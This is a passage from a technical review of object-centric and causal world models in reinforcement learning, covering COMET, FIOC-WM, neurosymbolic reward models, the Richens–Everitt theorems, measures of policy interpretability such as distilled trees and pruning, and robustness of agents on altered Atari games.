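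### A causal model with the wrong causes

A program can predict every recorded step correctly and still be wrong about causes. Dillies and colleagues' own proposal, COMET, provides a clear example.

COMET tries to recover the exact rules of an Atari game as equations. It compares the objects on the screen with the console's memory and looks for short formulas that connect them. For instance, it might find that the ball's height on the screen is the number in one memory cell minus 14. It then searches for the formula that updates that cell, perhaps adding the number in a second cell at each step. If a formula includes a new cell, COMET looks for that cell's update rule, and continues until it has a rule for every cell in its formulas. Finally, GPT-4o labels the cells, identifying the second cell in this example as the ball's vertical speed.

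COMET analyzed about 8,000 steps of Pong and a similar sample of Freeway, both played by a person. It correctly found the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds in Pong, and the counters that make some of Freeway's cars move only every third or fourth frame.

But COMET also concluded that the ball's vertical speed drives the opponent's paddle. The opponent's program actually compares the paddle's position with the ball's and moves the paddle towards the ball. The wrong formula fits well because the vertical speeds of the paddle and ball nearly always match, and it is simpler than the correct one. This is much the same mistake as the Pong shortcut that COMET was meant to protect agents from. In Freeway, COMET's formula for a car's movement included a memory cell that indicates whether the game is over. The cell always held −1 during play, so the formula used it in place of a constant.

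Dillies and colleagues caught these errors by checking the formulas against the game. When they changed the Freeway cell by hand, the car's speed stayed the same. They plan to build such interventions into COMET. They present accurate causal models as a way to make agents robust, but they did not train or test an agent with the extracted models. Like OCAtari, COMET needs access to the game's memory.

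### Interactions between learned objects

Other recent systems learn from images and keep most of the model neural. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one called FIOC-WM. It uses slot attention to separate objects, and divides each object's representation into properties that stay constant, such as colour or mass, and properties that change, such as position. It predicts the changing part d of object i as:

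next dᵢ = f_self(object i, action) + Σⱼ f_inter(object i, object j)

The sum covers only the objects interacting with i at that moment, so the system must also learn which objects affect which. To move a kettle to the stove, a high-level policy first chooses an interaction between the robot's arm and the kettle, then one between the kettle and the stove. A low-level policy carries out each choice.

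These are the success rates when objects had new attributes or new combinations of attributes. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are neural world-model agents that don't represent objects separately, while EIT represents objects but has no world model.

| Task | FIOC-WM | DreamerV3 | EIT | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes and switches | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Household tasks (iGibson) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
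| Tabletop tasks (Libero) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Two other methods did slightly better than FIOC-WM at pushing cubes and switches, although the paper's text describes FIOC-WM as consistently better in all generalisation tasks. Its advantage was clearer when the robot had to combine skills in new ways. In a kitchen, FIOC-WM succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 59% for DreamerV3 and 65% for EIT.

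In an experiment on Libero, replacing the learned interactions with the assumption that every object always affects every other lowered success from 0.81 to 0.63 on the training task and from 0.70 to 0.52 on new combinations. Both drops were 0.18, so the interaction structure made the agent better overall without shrinking its generalisation gap. Removing the two-level policy lowered success even more, particularly on new combinations, where it fell to 0.42.

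FIOC-WM's interaction graph is readable only in that it shows which objects are affecting each other. The functions that describe those effects are still neural networks. The word "causal" can also mean less than it appears to. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) reports better performance than leading agents on several tasks with many objects, but states that its "causality" means dependency between the network's inputs, not what the term means in causal inference. By that definition, the lamp in the earlier example could count as highly causal.

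### Changing the reward without new experience

Most neural world models learn to predict rewards along with the environment's dynamics. If the goal moves to another room, their predictions of movement may still be accurate, but their reward predictions are still based on the old goal. Because the internal state is a list of numbers with no labels, nobody can write the new goal in terms of it.

In August 2026, three researchers at KU Leuven proposed a compromise. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, keep DreamerV3's neural model of how the environment changes, but force its reward predictions to pass through a few named symbols. The network first estimates the probability of each symbolic state s from its internal state z (including its memory). A written rule then gives the reward for s:

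P(reward | z) = Σₛ P(reward | s) · P(s | z)

In a grid world, the symbols might be the agent's column and row. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the agent being in the goal's column and 0.8 to it being in the goal's row, the predicted chance of a reward is their product, 0.72. To move the goal, someone changes its coordinates in the written rule. The network already estimates the probabilities of other columns and rows, so it needs no new experience.

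The symbols don't have to describe everything, because the neural part of the model can represent what they leave out. For example, an agent's coordinates determine whether it has reached the goal, but choosing a move also requires the direction it is facing, which the neural part can represent. Leaving information to the neural part limits interpretability, since people can read the goal and the estimated coordinates but not the model of movement.

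The researchers trained agents to reach a fixed goal in grids and 3D mazes with four rooms, and to push boxes to fixed targets in Sokoban. They then moved the goal to the opposite room, or the targets to the opposite side. In one test, the agent planned with the changed model and did no further learning. The search could examine 256 possibilities before each move. These are the success rates of models that had received the correct symbols for every training state, with tasks graded mainly by distance to the goal:

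| Environment | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Large grid | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Small 3D maze | 78% | 100% | 67% |
| Large 3D maze | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The average success rate was 75.6%. Planning with a perfect simulator and the same search budget succeeded only 79.3% of the time, so most of the failures came from the search rather than the learned model. However, each entry in the table covers only nine episodes.

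In the other test, the researchers trained a new policy entirely inside the changed world model. Agents with full symbol labels adapted almost immediately in all five environments. DreamerV3 first had to learn a new reward predictor from stored experience relabelled with the new rewards. It adapted only in the small grid, and only when the researchers let its whole world model keep training. Tamassia and colleagues call both tests zero-shot because neither uses new experience. Under the stricter definition, which rules out further training, only the planning test qualifies.

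DreamerV3 had also failed to learn the original task in the large grid and in Sokoban, which might explain why it failed to adapt there. But a version of the new model without symbol labels failed to learn the same two tasks and still adapted in four of the five environments when given the relabelled experience. The structure therefore seems to have helped even without symbol labels.

Changing the goal by hand requires correct symbols. A network trained on reward alone can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which its "coordinates" only distinguish the training goal from everywhere else. The researchers also tested labelling only certain places, such as the centre of each room. This usually worked, but the labelled places included the test goals, so someone had to anticipate where the goal might go.

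The method also requires any new reward to use the existing symbols, so a model with only coordinates cannot be given the goal "face north". The dynamics must stay the same too, so the design would not help an agent whose controls had been reversed.

### Does robustness require a causal model?

The systems so far receive some structure from their designers. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, approach the matter from the other end. They prove that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, however anyone built or trained it. The theorem depends on these premises:

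- The environment is a causal Bayesian network that includes all common causes, and each variable has finitely many values.
- The agent's decision does not alter the environment variables that determine its payoff. A doctor who rates patients' risk satisfies this condition, because the rating does not change the disease. A robot that moves objects does not.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to.
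- The agent learns which change has occurred, and then chooses a policy whose expected payoff is within a small amount δ, its *regret*, of the best possible.
- It can do this for every *local intervention* on every environment variable, and for random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule, for example by setting it to "on", reversing it or adding 3. The agent must also cope when some of its inputs disappear.

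Under these conditions, the agent's choices reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of its payoff. The recovered model is exact if δ is zero. If δ is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may miss weak causal links. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require a precise balance, as when a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but never changes its average.

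The door example shows how the proof works. Hide the switch and the lamp from an optimal agent, and tell it that someone will force the door shut with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. If p is the probability that the door is open when left alone, walking is worth:

(1 − q)(2p − 1) − q

The agent should stop walking when this falls below zero. If it stops at q = 1/3, then 2p − 1 = 1/2, so p is 0.75. An observer has learned how often the door is open from the agent's choices alone. If the test is repeated with the switch forced on, the agent keeps walking until q = 1/2, which gives p = 1. With the switch forced off, a similar test that sometimes forces the door open gives p = 0, so the door depends on the switch. The general proof uses the points where an agent changes its choice to reconstruct the whole network, one variable at a time.

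A companion theorem states the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after these changes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) builds a planner on a causal model and represents a change in the environment as an intervention on that model. The planner tracks the probabilities of states and changes together, so it can plan even when the change that occurred is unknown.

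### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem places no conditions on the agent's architecture, so it does not imply that a robust agent's model is symbolic, readable or built in by a designer. A large neural network that met the premises would count as having learned the model, just as a planner with written rules would. If anything, this supports the rival view that varied training can replace built-in structure.

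It doesn't guarantee that such training will succeed, either. Richens and Everitt point out that learning a causal model is impossible if the training data don't contain the information to identify it. No amount of data from the original room with the switch, lamp and door could show whether the lamp or the switch opens the door. Someone would have to interfere with the lamp or the switch, or make further assumptions.

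The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects to the term "world model" because it suggests that the agent contains a representation of the world and consults it when making decisions. The theorem the post summarizes establishes only that an outside observer could reconstruct a causal model by questioning the agent about many interventions. Similarly, an observer can assign a utility function to anyone whose bets are consistent enough, without showing that the person calculates utilities.

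This objection seems right, and it matters for interpretability. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently robust controller. But extraction requires a list of the relevant variables and answers about a very large set of interventions. The extracted model would describe what the agent's choices imply, not necessarily how the agent makes them.

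Another objection in the same post is that it is unnatural for the agent to be told of each intervention directly, since real agents have to detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt had partly anticipated this objection. They argue that adapting to an unknown change is at least as hard as adapting to a known one, so any knowledge required for the easier task is also required for the harder one. This defends the theorem, but the theorem's premise is still very demanding, so success in a few altered Atari games would not show that an agent has a full causal model.

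The earlier result covered only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excluded most reinforcement learning. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to agents whose actions do affect the environment, such as a robot in a factory.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with changes in the goal. Their agent must be good at many goals that involve a sequence of steps. An observer can offer it a choice between incompatible goals, such as making an unreliable action succeed at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. Its preference shows which it is better placed to achieve, and repeating the question with different values of k reveals the action's success rate P. The error in the estimate is at most:

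√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of 10 steps and 0.07 for goals of 100. Being competent at longer tasks therefore requires a more accurate model. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

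Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes both assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, and it needs to do well only on average over the test goals, not on every one. If the agent sees only part of the state, it can succeed only with a memory that separates histories with different likely futures. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* also addresses limited observation, using repeated restarts to test the agent from nearly the same position.

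These results about goals recover less causal structure than the 2024 theorem. They show that an agent's behaviour contains predictions of what each action will do, but Nayebi notes that such predictions do not generally identify how the parts of a state affect one another at the same moment. These predictions also do not settle counterfactual questions. For example, if going left and going right each succeed half the time, an agent may have both probabilities exactly right, but they do not determine whether going right would have worked on an occasion when going left failed.

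## Measuring whether people can understand the policies

A policy can be fully explicit and still be very hard to read. INSIGHT, a 2024 system, plays Pong with one formula for each action. In the version that Emunds and colleagues print, a single formula has more than 20 terms, many of them products of two paddle positions. Few people could use it to predict the agent's next action.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton argued that no type of model is inherently readable. A very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network, even though people usually think of trees as readable and neural networks as opaque.

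How easily someone can understand a policy also depends on whether they want to work out a single decision or read the whole policy. Working out a single decision means following the policy from one state to an action. Reading the whole policy can take far longer, because a decision tree may contain a thousand tests and use only ten for any one decision. Lipton counts both tasks as simulatability.

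Predicting behaviour in new states is harder, since the reader has to anticipate many decisions and how the game will respond to them. Finding and repairing a fault also requires an idea of what the policy should do. Researchers knew that a Pong agent should follow the ball, which is how they could notice that it was following the wrong paddle. Nearly all available measurements concern single decisions or the length of the whole policy.

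### Running time and size as substitutes for readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two proxies that a computer can measure. The time a policy takes to choose an action is a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

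They took trained networks for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games with object lists. Using DAgger and related methods, they distilled these networks into four types of policy:

- linear policies, which score each action with a weighted sum of the measurements
- decision trees
- oblique trees, whose questions can combine several measurements
- small neural networks.

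Repeated runs with different sizes produced about 40,000 policies, but only about 400 of them were for Atari games.

Timing the original policies would have mostly compared their software implementations, because a network normally runs as a few optimised array operations, while a tree may run as ordinary code. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" every policy into a plain Python program that writes out each calculation and comparison and performs them one at a time. Before unfolding, measurements were nearly the same for policies of the same type, regardless of how many parameters they had.

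After unfolding, trees chose actions faster than networks, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Which type is more readable therefore depends on whether readability is measured by speed or by size.

### A tree and a formula for the same car

In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. Kohler and colleagues print an unfolded linear policy for this task, which scores the three actions as follows:

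push left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

no push = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630

push right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Here x is the car's position and v is its velocity, which is positive when the car moves right. At x = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. In both cases the car pushes in the direction it is already moving.

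A tree with one question can express almost the same strategy, which is to push right if the car is moving right and push left otherwise. Following it takes one comparison, while the linear policy takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons.

The two policies are not identical, however. At x = 0 and v = 0.06, the linear scores are −1.27, 0.73 and 0.55, so the car coasts. A reader could easily miss this in the formulas, but a tree that did the same thing would need a visible branch for it.

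A tree that closely copied the three-line linear policy would also be much larger. The boundary between pushing left and pushing right is a sloping line, v = (1.732x + 0.521)/39.067. An ordinary tree tests position and velocity separately, so it can only approximate the line with a staircase, and finer steps need more tests. A full tree with ten levels contains 1,023 tests, although each decision uses only ten of them.

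The example also shows a weakness of running time as a proxy. Multiplying by 30.830 takes a computer about as long as comparing two numbers, but it takes a person with pencil and paper longer.

### When a readable policy costs reward

Small networks tended to earn the most reward on the classic control tasks, and trees tended to earn the most on the Atari games. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently, a small network gave the best combination of reward and readability by either measure, and a tree did in Pong.

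Making policies more readable did not always reduce their reward. In LunarLander, readability could increase up to a point without lowering reward. In Pong, only policies with at least a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can prevent overfitting, which is plausible. But they fitted the imitating networks with default settings, so better tuning might have helped the less readable policies.

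No distilled policy of any of the four types reached the 2,000 points that counted as solving Seaquest, whose state contains 180 values, compared with 20 in Pong. Across tasks, the number of values in the state was the most important predictor of how readable a good policy would be. It accounted for 81% of the total importance when predicting running time and 36% when predicting size. None of the four types uses variables that can stand for any object, so the study does not test whether relational rules would work better in games with many objects.

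Networks that were more readable by these measures were also easier to check formally. The researchers generated 500 random questions per task about whether any state within a certain range could lead to a certain kind of action. The time needed to prove that no state could do so grew exponentially as the networks became less readable. The researchers did not compare these times with those for trees, which require different verification software.

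The evidence that a policy's running time and size reflect how well people can understand it is mostly indirect. Kohler and colleagues note that their results agree with earlier user studies, but much of that work concerned models that classify data, not agents that make a series of decisions. They also justify unfolding partly because it restores differences expected from those studies, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

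The measures also don't account for meaning. The unfolded MountainCar program uses `s[0]` and `s[1]` for position and velocity. Descriptive names would help a reader, but they would make the file larger and so less readable by this measure. Programs with loops are also difficult to measure because their unfolded length can change from one step to the next.

### Counting rules and checks

For rule-based policies, researchers can count the rules, the conditions in them and the average number of conditions someone has to check before reaching a decision. Emunds and colleagues give these figures for Seaquest:

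| Policy | Rules | Predicates | Checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The figure of 23.56 is the average number of checks a person makes if they work down the list until a rule applies and each rule is equally likely to be the one that applies. A decision takes one check with NUDGE's first rule, two with the second, six with the third, and all 46 with the last of the sixteen. Reversing the order of the rules would raise the average to 25.3 without changing the policy.

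But NUDGE combines the weighted results of all its rules, so a person simulating it exactly has to check all 46 conditions and do some arithmetic. The count therefore understates the work of following NUDGE.

It understates NEXUS's complexity much more, because it leaves out the neural skills, each a network with three layers of 64 units. Someone who follows the NEXUS rules correctly will know that the submarine is trying to rescue a diver, but not whether it will move left or right.

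The mixed version has the lowest count, but its choices are harder to follow than the symbolic version's because a neural network makes the final choice of skill. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that their figures cover only the symbolic layer. They also note that three or four conditions fit comfortably within human working memory, but they have not tested the policies with people.

### Pruning a tree

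A distilled tree can be more complex than its policy requires. Emunds and colleagues print a SCoBot tree for Pong in which at least four questions lead to the same action whatever the answer. Deleting them would shorten the tree without affecting play.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) made such deletions automatically, then removed branches that do affect play. They distilled networks for ten control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, the end points that specify an action. They then compared three ways of pruning: limiting the tree's depth, stopping where nearly all the training examples have the same action, and removing parts the agent seldom uses.

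The usage-based method runs the policy, counts how often it visits each part of the tree and tries removing a batch of the least-visited parts. It then runs the smaller tree to see how much reward it earns. If the reward is too low, the method splits the batch in half and tries again, so that it can keep only the parts that matter. The minimum acceptable reward at each step is:

R_min = min(max(R_previous − Δ, Φ), Γ)

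Suppose the original tree earns 200, and the settings give Δ = 10, Φ = 140 and Γ = 190. Each new tree may then earn up to 10 points less than the one before, but never less than 140. The cap of 190 prevents one lucky score from making the next requirement too strict. Small losses over several trees can still total 30% of the original reward.

This method did best in most of the environments. These are selected results for a version of LunarLander with continuous engine control:

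| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the original network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves has 31 checks, down from 1,023, and still scores just over the 200 points that count as solving the task. This makes the whole policy much easier to read. The gain is smaller for someone following a single decision, which would take five checks instead of ten if both trees were evenly balanced.

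The reward of 206.4 may be partly luck, though. Rewards varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 91 for this tree, and as the tree shrank, the average fell to 137 before recovering. Anyone who picks the best small tree from such a series should test it again on new episodes.

Pruning occasionally improved performance, as in Acrobot, perhaps by removing overfitted branches. But some trees got much less reward than the network even before pruning. In HalfCheetah, the initial tree's reward was 5,023, compared with 8,898 for the network.

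Removing seldom-used branches also poses a risk for safety checks, because a branch that handles a rare emergency may have little effect on average reward. Ringer and Tokic check the reward because some rarely visited parts are crucial, but a limited number of test episodes could miss the emergency. Their method does record every edit and its measured effect, so a reviewer can see what it removed.

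They, too, measured only a proxy for human understanding. They note that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to understand than a smaller one, and call for user studies to find out which measures match how well people understand the trees.

### Studies with people

In *Symbols and Neurons* (July 2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning and concluded that studies with human subjects are scarce.

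One exception is *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), which extends SILVER to games with more than two actions. SILVER, introduced in 2025, uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the features that influenced it. For Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, the program searched for a state on the boundary between each of the 36 pairs of actions, ran the trained network on each state, and fitted a decision tree to the resulting actions.

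The researchers recruited 30 people with previous training in reinforcement learning. Each participant received four Ms. Pac-Man states and the tree that imitated a PPO agent, and had to predict which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy and response times, and asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They conclude that the method substantially improves human understanding of the agent.

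The inference task cannot show an improvement, because participants used only one tree and there was no comparison group with a larger tree, a different type of policy or no explanation. The task was also narrow. In one example, the reader checks that feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 at most 2,305 and feature 2 at most 6,695, and arrives at action 7. Correct answers would show that people can simulate a single decision by comparing numbers and following branches, but not that they can predict the agent's play or find a fault in it.

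Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) later ran a larger study in *ReShap*. They fitted their trees to every state the network visited in 1,000 episodes, instead of a few boundary states. They then gave 50 people a similar task, with four questions about one Ms. Pac-Man tree and a trust rating at the end. They present the answers, times and ratings as charts, and conclude that the method preserves comprehensibility and trust. This study also had no comparison group for the inference task.

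A more serious problem is that nobody could answer the questions from the tree that Qian and colleagues print. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree first tests feature 13. The earlier paper's example uses the same three features, and the values are similar in size to those in that paper. The questions therefore appear to come from the earlier study. If so, they provide little evidence about the new method, and the two studies may not be independent.

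The printed ReShap trees are also shortened to three levels for readability, but the reported game scores come from the full trees. These results therefore don't show that any single tree is both easy to read and able to play well.

Someone who understands a distilled tree perfectly may still be wrong about the network it imitates. Qian and Zhao report that a tree for the game RoadRunner played better than the original DQN but chose the same action in only 54.7% of states. In LunarLander, a ReShap tree agreed with the DQN in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression model agreed in 73.0% and earned almost twice the DQN's return. Agreement and performance are separate measures, and neither measures how well a reader understands the policy.

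Both studies with people tested trees with numbered features. Neither tested logical rules with variables, the type of policy that supporters of symbolic reasoning most strongly claim is readable.

### Readable rules about unknown features

The numbered features in the Ms. Pac-Man trees come from a neural network that compresses the screen into 16 values. Nobody knows what feature 13 represents, and both papers list this as a limitation. Qian and colleagues used a language model to explain a decision in plain English. The explanation was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This repeats the path through the tree without mentioning a ghost, a pellet or a wall.

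Their LunarLander tree, by contrast, takes physical measurements as inputs. In one path, the spacecraft is falling faster than the tree's threshold and is not rotating much in one direction, so the tree fires the main engine. This path has three tests, as in Ms. Pac-Man, but here a reader can see why the action makes sense and could object if it did not. Measuring readability by counting rules or leaves would give both paths the same score.

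A readable rule over meaningless symbols explains how the action follows from the symbols, but not what the agent is responding to in the game, which is usually more important for finding a fault. People could notice the Pong shortcut because the tree named the two paddles. A tree that compared feature 5 with feature 9 could have contained the same mistake without giving anyone a reason to suspect it.

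A wrong name may be worse than no name, because readers who see only a number can tell that they don't know what it means. If a driving policy takes a reasoning shortcut, such as labelling pedestrians as red lights, a person could predict every decision correctly, give the policy a high trust rating and still be wrong about why the car stops.

In a better experiment, people would therefore see policies of the same length, some with correct names, some with misleading names and some with none. They would predict behaviour in unfamiliar states and try to find a planted fault, with the original game on screen so that they could check the symbols against it.

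## Transfer tested on altered games

If an agent that used to win at Pong starts to lose when the ball moves faster, it may have learned a poor strategy, or a good one that is too slow for the new speed. People would probably lose points too, so the result is weak evidence about what the agent learned.

Making the opponent weaker is a more informative test. A player who follows the ball should do at least as well as before, so an agent that does worse was probably relying on something other than the ball.

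A change that a designer expects to make a game easier may not do so, but testing with human players can check this. If people keep or improve their scores while an agent's score drops, added difficulty is not the cause. Human scores can also help detect changes that reduce the points available. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo, for example, makes it easier to reach the child but also removes the points for punching monkeys. Even a perfect player might then score less, in which case human scores should fall too.

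### Editing a game's memory

Many of the altered Atari games in earlier sections come from the HackAtari suite, which *HackAtari* (2024) introduced. The suite includes simplified and recoloured games and now has more than 200 variations.

HackAtari overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, for example, it can freeze the cars in place, so the player no longer has to time the crossing. In Kangaroo, it can stop the monkeys from appearing. In River Raid, it can straighten the river that the player's plane follows.

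This technique can change only what the memory contains. *JAXtari* points out that the positions of Kangaroo's ladders are not stored there, so HackAtari cannot move them, and that most of HackAtari's changes switch something off. These changes suit tests with easier games, but they leave out an important test of relational structure. A rule that sends the player towards a ladder on the right should work wherever the ladder is, and HackAtari cannot check this.

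Blüml and colleagues cite the original HackAtari experiments as showing that deep agents perform equally well when they train on the altered games themselves. If an agent trained only on the ordinary game fails on an altered one, the failure therefore comes from the policy it learned rather than from the difficulty of the altered game.

### Comparing agents with people

The scores against Pong's lazy opponent came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), in which Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues compared agents with human players on 15 games, including Breakout, Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. The agents trained only on the ordinary games. Some altered versions were strict simplifications, and others were meant to be as hard as the originals.

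The paper gives the number of variations as both 30 and 32, and the number of human participants as both 128 and 134. These differences are too small to matter much. But even 134 participants would be only about nine per game if each person played one game, so the human results for individual games are less certain than the overall pattern.

The study measures how much a player's score changes relative to random play:

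change = [(S_altered − R_altered) − (S_ordinary − R_ordinary)] / |S_ordinary − R_ordinary|

S is the player's score and R is the score of random play in the same version of the game. Subtracting R_altered matters because removing enemies can raise a random player's score too. A change of 0 means the player kept its whole lead over random play, and −100% means it lost all of that lead.

In Pong, PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 against the lazy opponent, while IMPALA's fell from 9 to 6. If random play scores −20.7 in both versions, PPO's lead over random play shrank by 85%, from 38.7 points to 5.7, and IMPALA's shrank by only 10%.

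The percentages can mislead when an agent started out barely better than random play. An agent whose lead over random play grows from 2 points to 20 has improved by 900%, although it may still play badly. A few such cases could distort an ordinary average, so researchers often average only the middle half of the results.

All the neural agents that played from pixels did worse on the simplified games, a drop that people did not show. The next table gives the average loss on the human-normalised scale, where 1 is the difference between the scores of random play and a reference human.

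| Agent | Input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | Pixels | 1.4 |
| C51 | Pixels | 1.4 |
| DQN | Pixels | 1.3 |
| PPO | Pixels | 1.2 |
| i-DQN | Pixels | 1.0 |
| IMPALA | Pixels | 0.5 |
| Convolutional network | Objects as white boxes | 0.7 |
| Convolutional network | A separate image for each type of object | 0.6 |
| Plain network | Object list | 0.6 |
| SCoBot | Objects and relations | 0.2 |

IMPALA stands out among the pixel agents because its average in the altered games was still above human level, even though it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. This was possible because its original scores were so high. An agent that starts at five times human level, for example, is still at two and a half times after losing half its score.

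### What object-centric agents withstood

The agents that received objects coped well when only colours changed, but most failed when the gameplay changed. They handled new colours partly because of how they get their input. An image that shows every object as a white box stays the same when the objects are recoloured, provided the detector still finds them. A tool that reads positions from the console's memory is also unaffected by new colours on the screen. These tests show that the policy can ignore colour, but not that a camera-based system would still recognise the objects.

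Removing the background can even make an agent less robust. In River Raid, Blüml and colleagues compared an agent that received ordinary pixels with agents that received only the objects, without the riverbanks. All of them scored about the same in the ordinary game, but not when the river was straight:

| Input | Ordinary river | Straight river |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7,849 | 6,689 |
| Objects with their original appearance | 7,939 | 2,904 |
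| Objects as white boxes | 8,077 | 2,705 |
| Boxes coloured by type of object | 8,160 | 2,833 |
| A separate image for each type of object | 7,954 | 2,932 |

The pixel agent lost 15% of its score, while the others lost between 63% and 67%. Agents that could not see the banks had presumably learned to steer by other cues, which stopped working when the river changed course. Their scores in the ordinary game were high, so it was not apparent there that their input lacked anything important.

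In Pong, too, hiding more detail did not always improve robustness. Against the lazy opponent, the agent that saw objects with their original appearance scored 20, while the three that saw simplified shapes scored between 8 and 12. Some of their results varied widely, such as those with white boxes, which ranged from about −2 to 20. All four agents scored a perfect 21 when the opponent was invisible, so success in one altered version of a game doesn't guarantee success in another.

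SCoBots, which calculate distances and other relations from a list of objects, had the smallest overall drop in the comparison with people, at about 20%. However, they lost at least 30% in six of the 15 games.

### Did the relations make the difference?

The fairest comparison for judging the effect of relations is between the SCoBots and the plain network that received an object list, because both had objects as input but only the SCoBots had relations. The SCoBots lost 0.2 points and the plain network 0.6, which suggests that the relations helped.

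The relations may have helped simply by expressing positions in a more convenient form. In Derstroff and colleagues' experiments, switching a plain network to relative positions removed most of its performance loss in altered games, without rules or named relations, and ORBiT lost only 4%. A SCoBot's list of distances gives its network much the same advantage. These results provide no evidence that making the policy readable to people also helps.

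Rules that choose between skills have a mixed record in simplified games, since NEXUS's rules helped greatly in Seaquest but not in Kangaroo.

The SCoBots' small loss also looks less impressive once their starting score is taken into account. A loss of about 0.2 points that amounts to about 20% implies that they started near human level, at roughly 1.0, and ended at roughly 0.8. IMPALA lost more than twice as many points but still finished above 1. Someone who wanted the most robust policy might choose a SCoBot, while someone who wanted the highest average score in the altered games would choose IMPALA. (The published figures are rounded, so the SCoBots' starting and final scores are only approximate.)

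IMPALA's result also counts against the claim that agents need symbols to cope with altered games. IMPALA received no object list or relations, yet it lost slightly fewer points than the plain network that received an object list. It still did badly in most of the games, so its result does not show that pixels are enough. But the gap between IMPALA and the other pixel agents was larger than the gap between IMPALA and the SCoBots, so the training method and network can matter as much as the input.

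People also supplied much of the SCoBots' knowledge by deciding what counts as an object and which relations to calculate. The extraction tool then provided nearly perfect positions. This is a legitimate way to build an agent, but the result does not show that an agent could discover useful relations by itself. The list of relations can also contain a shortcut, as it did in Pong with the distance between the two paddles.

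### One game is a narrow education

All the agents in the human comparison learned a single version of each game. More practice at ordinary Pong would teach them little about whether to follow the ball or the opponent's paddle. The drops therefore show only what these agents learn from one unvaried game, not what the same networks would learn if the opponent sometimes stood still during training.

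The human participants already knew what roads are, so they could see that stationary cars make crossing easier, whereas the agent had experienced only Freeway. Their results can still show whether the altered game is harder to play, but comparing them with the agent is a poor test of whether people learn better than neural networks from the same experience.

The size of the drop also varies between studies, and learning from pixels does not always lead to a large one. Derstroff and colleagues' pixel agent lost only 7% on average in altered games. Stationary cars in Freeway did not lower its score, although Delfosse and colleagues use crossing a road without moving traffic as an example of a simple task that agents fail. The two studies used different sets of games, and differences in the variations or the training may also have contributed to the discrepancy.

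### Newer results

Two follow-ups in 2026 came from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt. In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) studied object channels, the format that gives each type of object its own image. They found that object channels substantially improved zero-shot robustness in altered Atari games while keeping performance in the ordinary games competitive.

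Agents given both the channels and raw pixels were also more robust than agents given pixels alone, and they needed less experience to learn. This combination seems a sensible response to the River Raid problem, because the network can use the objects while the pixels still show the riverbanks. It gives the network information about objects and their positions, but no explicit relations or rules.

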